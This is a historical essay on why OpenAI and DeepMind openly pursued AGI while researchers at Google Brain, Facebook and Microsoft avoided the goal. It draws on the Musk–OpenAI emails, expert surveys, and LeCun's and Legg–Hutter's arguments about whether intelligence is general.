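OpenAI began partly as a reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit.

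The email is public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission. Both sides have published correspondence that helps their case, so the record is unusually detailed but selective. An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

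OpenAI's founders stated the goal plainly in their early emails. In one from June 2015, listed in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Altman wrote that the proposed lab's mission would be to "create the first general AI and use it for individual ...". Musk replied, "Agree on all." That November Musk suggested calling the lab Freemind, to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". By February 2016 he was telling colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

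Musk and Thiel both backed DeepMind before Google bought it, and both were later among OpenAI's first donors. OpenAI is therefore not a wholly independent second example of founders starting a lab to pursue AGI, because some of its early money came from the same small circle of people who took AGI seriously. It's hard to say whether OpenAI would have existed without DeepMind.

### The launch statement

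The founders were more guarded in public. The December launch statement (OpenAI, 2015) never used the term AGI. It gave the company's goal as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders wrote that existing systems were "impressive but narrow", but that people would keep removing their limits, and in the extreme case AI would match humans at virtually every intellectual task.

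In its launch statement, OpenAI wrote that it was hard to predict when "human-level AI" might come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI hoped to become that institution. This was a much milder goal than creating the first general AI. Someone who read only the launch statement might have thought OpenAI meant to be ready for AGI, without necessarily building it.

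OpenAI's announcement may have been mild because it was written for two audiences. Greg Brockman, who became the lab's chief technology officer, wanted it to appeal to the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire, though he told Musk he would be comfortable with a stronger message. Musk wanted the public to root for the lab. In 2015 the term "AGI" would have put off many of those researchers and meant nothing to most of the public. OpenAI's founders left it out even though they had already agreed on the goal in private, so its absence from Google Brain's or Microsoft's announcements is weaker evidence than it seems that those labs didn't share the goal.

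The statement on OpenAI's site now says the founders want AI to be as widely distributed "as possible", but sources from 2015 quote it as "as is possible safely". The earlier wording appears in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). These sources are better evidence of what the founders said in 2015 because they were published at the time.

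### A billion dollars on paper

The launch statement also announced that funders had committed $1 billion, a figure chosen partly for appearances. Three weeks earlier, when a smaller sum was under discussion, Musk had told Brockman and Altman that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M" to avoid looking hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He offered to cover whatever others did not provide.

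OpenAI said at the time that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the next few years. OPB puts Musk's contribution over the first years at $38 million. According to Field, Musk's money manager withheld the usual quarterly payment of $5 million in August 2017, and Musk told him to keep withholding it. Judging OpenAI's working commitment by its launch announcement would therefore have overestimated it many times over.

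### The mission as a recruiting tool

Three days before OpenAI's launch statement appeared, Musk wrote to Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In his draft, he said that the pay would be low compared with other offers, and that he hoped the goal and the structure would matter more to the best people in the field.

OpenAI's first offers were $175,000 a year, plus a small stake in the start-ups backed by Y Combinator. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's lab. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team and had been cornering people at the field's main conference. He reported that the recruits were cheerful about it and said DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI still raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the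 next day.

The mission evidently mattered a lot to these people, but there was a limit to how much pay they would give up for it. Brockman told Musk in early 2018 that OpenAI was losing people, "but pretty much only on comp" (pay). One recruit earning $800,000 at Facebook was close to accepting in 2016 but worried about taking such a large pay cut.

Recruitment also shaped the lab's policy on publishing. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. He thought it would be fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." On an early mission page, OpenAI promised never to keep information private for private benefit, but said it expected to withhold some technologies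 in the long term for safety. The page didn't mention recruitment, but the two accounts are compatible, since Sutskever was also worried about safety.

OpenAI's public mission was meant to attract recruits as well as to state its goal. Its leaders chose their words, the funding figure they publicized and, for a while, their publication policy with job candidates in mind. Every private indication is that they were also trying to build AGI.

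### The Charter

OpenAI made the goal explicit in its April 2018 Charter, stating that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It would try to build AGI directly, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

The draft of the Charter that Altman sent Musk a week before the final version had a narrower economic test for AGI, based on "economically-valuable creative work". OpenAI then dropped "creative", which widened the test to every kind of paid work, including routine jobs. The test does not require a system to understand anything or to think as people do.

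The most unusual promise in OpenAI's Charter is to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would judge which rivals qualify and how close they are, so it could easily avoid keeping the promise. Still, the promise makes sense only for a company that expects somebody to build AGI.

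The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) treated the Charter as a change of direction and concluded that OpenAI was now "all-in on AGI". That was a fair description of OpenAI's public statements, but the emails show that the founders had held the goal since the summer of 2015, almost three years before they stated it this plainly. The emphasis has since shifted again, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from Altman that are less about a future AGI and more about the present.

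### Whether the goal directed the work

A mission can attract staff and money without changing the work people do each day. OpenAI's projects in 2017 included a program that played the video game *Dota 2* and a robot hand learning to solve a Rubik's cube, either of which an ambitious lab with no interest in AGI might have chosen.

Sutskever cited the goal of AGI when he argued for self-play and for more hardware at OpenAI. In June 2017 he described self-play, in which programs improve by competing with copies of themselves, as a key path to AGI, because a program's opponents improve as fast as it does. A month later he argued that AGI required fast computers and that past failures might all have come from machines that were too slow. He recommended that OpenAI go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and increase its hardware spending exponentially each year. OpenAI has published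 his estimate that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware.

Some of Sutskever's forecasts in that message were badly off, such as his expectation that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. But the message shows that OpenAI was planning its purchases around AGI. Because he sent it privately to OpenAI's main donor and a co-founder, AGI is unlikely to have been only a slogan.

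The plan needed much more money than donations were bringing in, and the founders began to discuss a for-profit company. Those talks broke down in September 2017 over control. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Musk replied that he would stop funding the lab until they committed to staying. Brockman and Sutskever had risked losing their largest donor over who would control a technology that did not yet exist, which is some of the strongest evidence in the record that they believed it could be built. But in their letter they also admitted that they hadn't objected sooner because the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions.

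On the other side, there is evidence that OpenAI, a nonprofit founded to escape commercial pressure, lent its best researchers to Tesla because Musk, a donor, asked. OpenAI claims in *The truth Elon left out* that in early 2017 he asked it to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and that Sutskever, Brockman, Karpathy and a colleague spent significant time on it. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk when it published this, but he certainly hired Karpathy for Tesla that June. In an email that Field lists, Musk wrote that the OpenAI people would "want to kill me" when he made the hire.

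Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, because its founders had concluded that they could not afford to pursue general intelligence as a charity. The company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and Microsoft invested that July.

Google's resources explain much of that pressure. In the same July 2017 message, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's lab between 15,000 and 20,000. He wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. These are a rival's guesses, and most of Google Brain's chips were presumably used for work unrelated to AGI. If the guesses are roughly right, Google Brain had more than 150 times as many chips as OpenAI, though it had never declared AGI as its goal.

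## Why established researchers avoided the goal

Google Brain and similar labs probably left AGI unmentioned because of the backgrounds of the people who set their direction. Google Brain did not lack the means, since it had far more computing power than OpenAI. Large companies liked to put well-known academics in charge of AI research because they attract other good researchers. Facebook hired Yann LeCun from New York University, and Andrew Ng came from Stanford to help start Google Brain. Microsoft chose Eric Horvitz, a former president of the field's main professional association, to run its new AI unit. These people had built their careers in a field where talking about human-level machines damaged a researcher's credibility.

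Established researchers still needed academic credibility after they joined a company. All the industry researchers Work interviewed in 2016 said publishing in academic venues still mattered to them, and they understood that their employers allowed it partly to attract more researchers. The same reviewers and conference audiences therefore kept judging them. Work interviewed few people, and they had suggested one another, so their agreement may not mean much.

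Concern for academic reputation doesn't fully explain why some labs avoided the goal. Jeff Dean, another of Google Brain's first leaders, had made his name as an engineer at Google rather than as an academic. Hiring academics also doesn't by itself make a lab quiet about AGI. *Nature* estimated in 2016 that DeepMind had at least 144 researchers and had hired 65 per cent of them straight from academia. DeepMind's founders had set the goal before they hired anyone, so reputation probably mattered most at labs where academics chose the goal themselves.

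### Promises and lost money

The loss of credibility began with the founders' forecasts. Marvin Minsky, one of the four organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, predicted in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" (Mitchell, 2023, *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*). In 1973 the British government's research council published the Lighthill report, a harsh review of the field's progress, and university funding for AI in Britain fell steeply.

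Ambitious goals could also cost researchers funding. Nils Nilsson, who helped build Shakey, an early mobile robot, proposed work on general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) recalls potential sponsors asking, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" He told them it was supposed to be general-purpose, which seldom satisfied sponsors who had a specific problem to solve.

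People remembered AI's past crashes for a long time. In 2008 the editor of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* warned that another AI winter might come in the 2010s, although companies had warmed to the term "AI" again by then. An older academic told Work in 2016 that anyone who had lived through the last crash would wonder how to soften the end of the new boom. Most of the interviewees expected companies to lose interest in machine learning again and many researchers to return to universities.

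### Safer names

Researchers also protected themselves by calling their work something else. In the 1980s "expert systems" was a good name for a product, but after people lost faith in those programs, AI researchers began to say that expert systems weren't proper AI. In the early 1990s many researchers, like software sellers, avoided the name "artificial intelligence". According to Wikipedia's *AI effect*, they found that this also brought in more funding. "Machine learning" was one of the safer alternatives.

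Not all of this was disguise. Machine learning is a real subject with its own methods, and many of its researchers had come from statistics and had never wanted to build a mind. Nilsson mentions a similar case in work on human language, where a textbook suggested names such as "Language Engineering" because statistical methods were solving practical problems that older ones had not. The new names described what people were doing, but they also made the original aim easier to forget. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 1991 that nobody talked any more about replicating the full range of human intelligence.

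### Nilsson's complaint about respectability

Nilsson thought his colleagues had become too timid. In a 1995 article, "Eye on the Prize", he urged them to put more effort into generally intelligent systems alongside their specialised tools. In 2005 he published "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", whose title sounds like a colleague's reaction to the idea. In it he proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary paid jobs, from unskilled labour to management, that machines could do acceptably.

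Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* quotes Nilsson's most direct statement on reputation, in a passage that Santilli reproduces. Nilsson believed that concern for "respectability" had had "a stultifying effect" on some AI researchers. They told him that critics used to mock the field, but that it had since made solid progress and should not risk its standing. He thought this led more of them to work on programs that assist human thinking and fewer to work on programs that might match it. Bostrom adds that founders including Minsky and John McCarthy felt much the same.

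These men knew the field as well as anyone, but theirs was the generation that had made the failed promises, and they may have found it more comfortable to blame their successors' timidity than the difficulty of the problem. Some researchers who avoided the goal had also argued against it openly. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford rejected human-level AI as an aim on the grounds that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds and that there is "no shortage of humans".

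Ng's work at Stanford is harder to classify. Before he joined Google, he led a project to build a robot called STAIR that could fetch things, tidy rooms and hold a conversation. His team described it as a break with a 30-year trend of working on "fragmented AI subfields" and as a step towards "true integrated AI". This was close to what Nilsson wanted, and it was respectable at Stanford as a robotics project. Yet Ng later became known for comparing fears of hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

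### The company AGI kept

By the 2000s, the people who talked about general intelligence often worked outside universities, and some of them made academics uncomfortable. The best known was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a "singularity" in 2045, after which machines would improve themselves too fast for anyone to foresee the results. Even Nilsson, who expected human-level AI within the century, called some of Kurzweil's predictions "rather outlandish" and observed that the idea had provoked much derision.

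Shane Legg told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that people who talked about AGI in the early 2000s were seen as part of the lunatic fringe, and that DeepMind's founders still met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences in 2010. His account agrees with what other people were writing at the time, although DeepMind was famous by 2020 and a story of early ridicule makes later success look more impressive. DeepMind also looked for investors at a conference named after the singularity, which probably didn't help its standing with professors.

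Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, thought researchers' hostility to the goal was partly for show. In May 2006 he helped organise a workshop where academic and company researchers, including the leader of an IBM project on simulating the mind, met outspoken futurists. Goertzel (2007) found the gap between the two groups surprisingly small, and said that many of the academics were keener on the subject than they usually admitted to colleagues. But Goertzel wanted this to be true, and the academics he met had chosen to attend a workshop on AGI. He also estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at an ordinary AI conference would want to discuss the subject, and he regarded even that as progress.

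### Two statements by the profession

In 2008 Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who soon afterwards led Google's self-driving car project. None of the people who had named AGI took part, and neither did LeCun or Geoffrey Hinton, two of the researchers who would soon make neural networks dominant. The panel's brief included the prospect that computers would reach or surpass "human-level" abilities.

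Most members of the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. They chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and focusing on nearer problems. Some members wanted more research on what an intelligence explosion might involve.

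In this interim report, the two chairs wrote that AI scientists openly described progress as "somewhat disappointing in its pace". They gave no date for human-level AI, but they didn't call it impossible. They discussed the more radical possibilities mainly as a worry of lay people, encouraged by novels and films. A researcher who announced in 2009 that he was building general intelligence would have been endorsing an idea that the chairs associated mainly with lay people and fiction.

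Opinion shifted within about five years. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. Since then, he wrote, "a good fraction of AI researchers" had changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. More of them now thought human-level AI was approaching.

That shift hardly appears in the profession's next major statement. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that the Stanford University study of that name, which plans a series of reports over a century, grew out of the AAAI panel. The study's first report appeared in September 2016, six months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin led the 17 authors, who included a Microsoft researcher, the head of X (the experimental arm of Google's parent company),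 and Brooks. Five of the 17, including Stone, had been on the AAAI panel, so the two statements are not independent.

Stone's group considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and policing. They found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They wrote that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to soon, and that a race of superhuman robots was probably not possible. Most of the report was about applications, and because the group looked only 14 years ahead, they could leave AGI aside even if some of them expected it by 2050.

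### What researchers forecast

A survey of individuals, published without their names, should come closer to what they believe than a panel report, which contains what senior people are willing to sign. Katja Grace has led such a survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, according to the group's *FAQ*.

In 2016 Grace's team wrote to everyone who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. About one in five replied (352 of 1,634). The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. AI Impacts defines this as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without serious disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that it would be feasible by 2061.

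The forecasts depended heavily on wording. The team asked some respondents when machines could take over every occupation, which ought to happen at about the same time as machines beating people at every task. Their combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance only in about 2138, 77 years later than the forecast for tasks. Dates also tended to be later when people had to give the chance for a particular year instead of the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent.

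| Survey | Respondents | Even odds: every task | Even odds: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast for tasks barely moved in the six years after 2016, which included the release of GPT-3. It then came forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Grace's team had widened the 2023 survey from two publication venues to six, but the jump is too large for that alone to explain. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the 2024 results were "coming soon".

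The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer forecast, but it uses a different panel and definition, so its results can't be added to the table. In April and May 2026, experts considered a system that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of its happening by 2039.

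### Silence or sincere doubt

The researchers who stayed quiet may have had this goal but thought it unwise to say so, or they may have thought it too distant to work on. Some evidence supports each explanation.

Brooks (2018) believes that human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to the field in its first sixty years. If so, many people in the company labs had once wanted to build it, and Goertzel's academics still did. At least one lab is known to have been discreet about the goal. OpenAI's founders agreed on it in private, then left the term "AGI" out of their launch statement.

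The surveys suggest that researchers' doubt was sincere. Anonymous respondents had little to fear from colleagues, yet their typical estimate in 2016 was still 45 years until human-level AI. Selman's account also supports this, because he attributes the change of opinion to what machines had learned to do. Many researchers also had scientific reasons for doubt. LeCun questioned whether any intelligence is truly general, and most of the field did not expect larger networks and more computing power to be enough.

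A belief that AGI was decades away doesn't explain a lab's refusal to aim at it, because DeepMind's founders also expected to need decades and started anyway. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years, which might have justified a serious project at a company as rich as Google. The 77-year gap between the answers to two nearly equivalent questions also suggests that many respondents had never thought hard about the timing, so their doubt may have been sincere but poorly informed.

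Private records from the time would be the best evidence of whether researchers kept quiet about AGI to protect their reputations or because they doubted it was feasible. If Google Brain's leaders discussed a path to AGI in their emails while giving public talks about speech recognition, reputation would be the better explanation. If their emails were also about speech recognition, their public silence probably reflected their real views. The lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI produced this kind of evidence for OpenAI, but there is nothing comparable for Google Brain, Facebook or Microsoft. A period when AGI became respectable without any new technical results would also help test the two explanations. There hasn't been one, because the success of deep learning after 2012 brought better evidence, more money and higher standing all at once.

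I suspect that much of reputation's effect came earlier, by shaping what people came to believe. A student in 1995 who wanted to build a general intelligence would have had trouble finding a supervisor, a grant or a job. Such students changed subject or left, so the people who became professors were disproportionately those who found the goal unpromising. Academic incentives could also steer researchers away from AGI for a whole career, even if they never felt embarrassed about it. Voss and Jovanović point out that academics advance by publishing and by beating established benchmarks, on which an early attempt at general intelligence would do very badly.

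These researchers' caution fitted the record. Confident forecasts had failed for fifty years, and researchers had lost funding after each disappointment. Working on single problems had produced useful programs and clear measures of progress, including the image-labelling contest that established deep learning. According to Selman, the field had not predicted that advance, and many researchers had given up on neural networks. It was reasonable for a professor in 2010 to decline to promise AGI, but less reasonable to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, as members of the AAAI panel suggested. That was also a forecast, and the field's record gave little reason to trust its forecasts in either direction.

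## Facebook's lab and the case against general intelligence

Facebook's AI leaders argued against the idea of general intelligence more openly than those of any other large company. Yann LeCun, who founded its lab, thinks no intelligence is general, including human intelligence. Jerome Pesenti, who took charge of the company's AI work in 2018, told a reporter he did not believe in AGI. Yet LeCun had set up the lab to create human-like intelligence. Facebook's leaders could have been slowed by scientific doubts about whether the goal made sense, or about whether anyone yet knew how to reach it.

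### How the lab began

Facebook started doing research late and somewhat reluctantly. Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, said the company had long avoided research with no direct link to a product (Kahn, 2020, *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*).

LeCun did not want the job at first. In an account published by the NYU Center for Data Science, he recalls telling Facebook that he would not leave New York or his university, where he was working on subjects he couldn't pursue in industry, such as computational neuroscience. He suggested other people instead. After Mark Zuckerberg spoke to him by phone and then in person, Facebook agreed to let him remain a part-time professor and work from an office next door to the university. LeCun has said elsewhere that he also insisted on publishing the lab's research openly, which meant rival labs could read most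 of what his researchers found.

Facebook's public aim for the lab was vague. In his announcement of 9 December 2013, LeCun described an "ambitious, long-term goal of bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence" (reproduced in Drobnis (2013), *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*). Zuckerberg had said that October that he wanted AI to help make sense of the content people shared, according to South China Morning Post's *Facebook names NYU scientist to lead centre for artificial intelligence*. Neither man mentioned human-like intelligence, which Kahn describes as the lab's explicit goal from the start. Like OpenAI's founders two years later, they may have been bolder in private. LeCun came away from their meeting thinking Zuckerberg had "very, very ambitious goals", and Zuckerberg was also trying to buy DeepMind.

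By 2015 Zuckerberg had a more definite target. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (2015) quotes him as wanting to "get better than human level at all of the primary human senses" within five to ten years. He listed vision, hearing, language and "general cognition". When he described the goal again the next April, he mentioned only perception and language (BigDATAwire, 2016). In a similar forecast, covered by CIO's *Zuckerberg sees 'better than human' AI in next 10 years*, he added that this would not mean computers would "be thinking or be generally better".

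This target suited a company whose users posted photographs, videos and messages all day, and a lab could measure its progress on standard tests. One Facebook product, the assistant M, needed more than this. M could buy presents and book restaurants, but human operators checked its suggestions and wrote the replies. Facebook (2015) explained that M would need language, vision, prediction and planning before it could serve billions of people without operators. The company closed M in 2018.

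### LeCun's argument

LeCun makes his fullest case in a paper with three co-authors, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the claim that human intelligence is specialised. Evolution fitted people to survive in the physical world, so they find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a fairly ordinary program can beat him, so he is good only by human standards. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun says people are bad at chess because they can't hold enough of the tree of possible moves in memory. In a talk at Columbia Engineering, he said people still feel that their intelligence is general because they are unaware of the problems they can't imagine.

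He concludes that "general intelligence" is a bad name for what people have, and therefore for a machine that matches them. In the Columbia talk he nonetheless called human-level intelligence in machines possible and desirable, and in an online thread that O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* summarises, he denied that general intelligence exists but called human-level AI a useful goal. At Meta (called Facebook until 2021), his group used the name Advanced Machine Intelligence. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him explaining that they pronounced the initials "ami", French for "friend".

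The rest of the argument is about method. LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, a learned picture of how things behave that lets it predict the results of an action before taking it, much as a person can tell that a glass will fall if pushed off a table. A large language model learns to predict text, and LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching. Predicting video pixel by pixel would not help much either, because much of the detail is random. Goldfeder and colleagues favour systems that turn what they observe into a compact description and predict how that description will change.

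LeCun also has a mathematical objection to language models, which produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of being wrong, and the model can never recover from an error, the chance that an answer of n pieces is entirely right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent after 100 pieces and less than 1 in 20,000 after 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. A system that can notice and correct its mistakes may do much better.

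Most of these statements date from after 2020, so they are imperfect evidence of what guided the lab early on. But LeCun held the central view by 2016, when he compared intelligence to a cake in a well-known lecture. Learning from raw observation was the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning, DeepMind's speciality, was only the cherry. Someone who believed this had no reason to copy DeepMind or to spend heavily on scaling up methods that lacked the main ingredient.

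### Pesenti and the cost of progress

Pesenti's doubts were more practical. At a conference in July 2019, he cited OpenAI's finding that the computing needed for the most advanced systems had grown tenfold each year since 2012. He said of keeping up that pace, "That's just not possible" (VentureBeat, 2019). In December he told *Wired* that a leading experiment might cost seven figures but would not reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that" (interview reposted by the blogger JL, 2019). He expected the field to "hit the wall".

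Pesenti was probably right about the pace but wrong that training costs could not reach nine figures. OpenAI's chief executive later said that GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, had cost more than $100 million to train. Ilya Sutskever had urged OpenAI to increase its hardware spending exponentially two years before Pesenti called such growth impossible, so the two labs were planning with different expectations of how far spending could grow.

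In the *Wired* interview, Pesenti said his teams were trying to match human intelligence, according to Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019), and Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP* quotes him as saying they were "very, very far" from it. The next month he told Kahn, "I don't believe in AGI," and called it a bad term. He thought it wrong to treat human intelligence as a single general-purpose system, and he disliked the term's association with the singularity. He preferred to talk about software that could transfer skills between tasks or learn from less data. A more general system would do both, so he had kept much of the goal and divided it into parts that a lab could work on. After he left Meta, he was excited by large language models but still sceptical of the term "AGI", according to Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti*.

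The lab also had to be useful. Schroepfer told Kahn he judged it by its effect on Facebook's products, though with more patience than he would show a product team. After the 2016 American election, Facebook urgently needed software to screen posts for hate speech and disinformation, and nothing reliable existed. By 2020 the company depended heavily on AI, and LeCun told The Next Web (2020) that its services would "crumble" without it. The successes Pesenti listed for Kahn included RoBERTa, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, which Facebook used to find hate speech and bullying. OpenAI was also training networks on text, but as part of an effort to build AGI.

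### Whether "general" means anything

Shane Legg, the DeepMind founder who had suggested the name AGI, had already tried to define machine intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment is whatever supplies them, such as a maze or a game of chess. Their formula is:

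$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π. V is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ, scaled so that no environment gives more than 1. The sum covers E, the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

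The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter regard choosing the simple pattern as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

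IBM's Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It plays chess extremely well, but chess has a small weight because describing it takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue scores little on other tasks. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

LeCun's point about human limits is compatible with this definition. Legg and Hutter themselves thought human intelligence "far too limited" to serve as the standard. On their measure, breadth is a matter of degree, so Kasparov can be more general than Deep Blue without being good at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues object that, by the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning method is best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had answered this in 2007 by noting that the theorem assumes all problems count equally, while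 their formula weights them unequally. Goldfeder and colleagues argue more convincingly that no finite machine could perform strongly in every computable environment. That rules out a perfect score, but one machine can still score higher than another.

More seriously, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description in every case. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this made a practical test hard to build. By then Legg had co-founded DeepMind. He had a precise definition of intelligence but no easy way to measure the lab's progress toward it.

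LeCun and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis argued about this in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence made no sense, and Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he was more struck that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides can be right, because these practical limits don't rule out what a brain could learn in principle.

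LeCun and his co-authors want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which would learn to surpass people at any task people can do, as well as learn useful tasks they can't. This is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI, so they reject the term but keep the goal. Unlike many AGI researchers, they expect specialised systems to beat a single system that does everything. They also criticise other definitions as impossible to assess, yet leave "utility" undefined in their own.

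### The Roadmap and CommAI

Some of LeCun's own researchers were willing to call their goal general. In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) complained that the field had settled for narrow problems and neglected "general-purpose intelligent machines". They also made a version of Hassabis's argument ten years before he did, writing that people can, in practical terms, reason about any algorithm, at least with pencil and paper.

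They wanted a machine that could communicate in ordinary language and pick up new skills quickly. It would start with almost no knowledge and learn in a simulated world resembling an old text adventure game. One program, the Teacher, would set tasks and give rewards of plus or minus one. Another, the Environment, would carry out simple commands and report what happened. The machine itself, the Learner, would receive everything as a stream of bits and would have to discover letters and words on its own.

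In an early lesson the Teacher might ask the Learner for the command to move. The Learner would produce gibberish until it happened to send the right words to the Environment and got a reward. Later it would learn that "move two times" stands for a sequence of commands. To find an apple it would have to keep moving and looking until it saw one, or learn that asking the Teacher for directions was quicker. Each level would build on earlier skills, and rewards would become rarer as the Learner improved.

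Mikolov and two colleagues hoped to test Learners in a public competition. Developers would have access to the simulated world for a fixed period, and the organisers would then count how many unfamiliar tasks each Learner could complete in a given time. For instance, the Teacher might speak a new language, or the Learner might have to trade without having encountered the rules. They wanted to catch systems that memorise patterns from huge amounts of data, since these can seem to have learned a rule when they have only stored examples. They had no concrete design for the Learner. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) similarly criticises the plan for lacking concrete suggestions for some critical parts of an intelligent machine.

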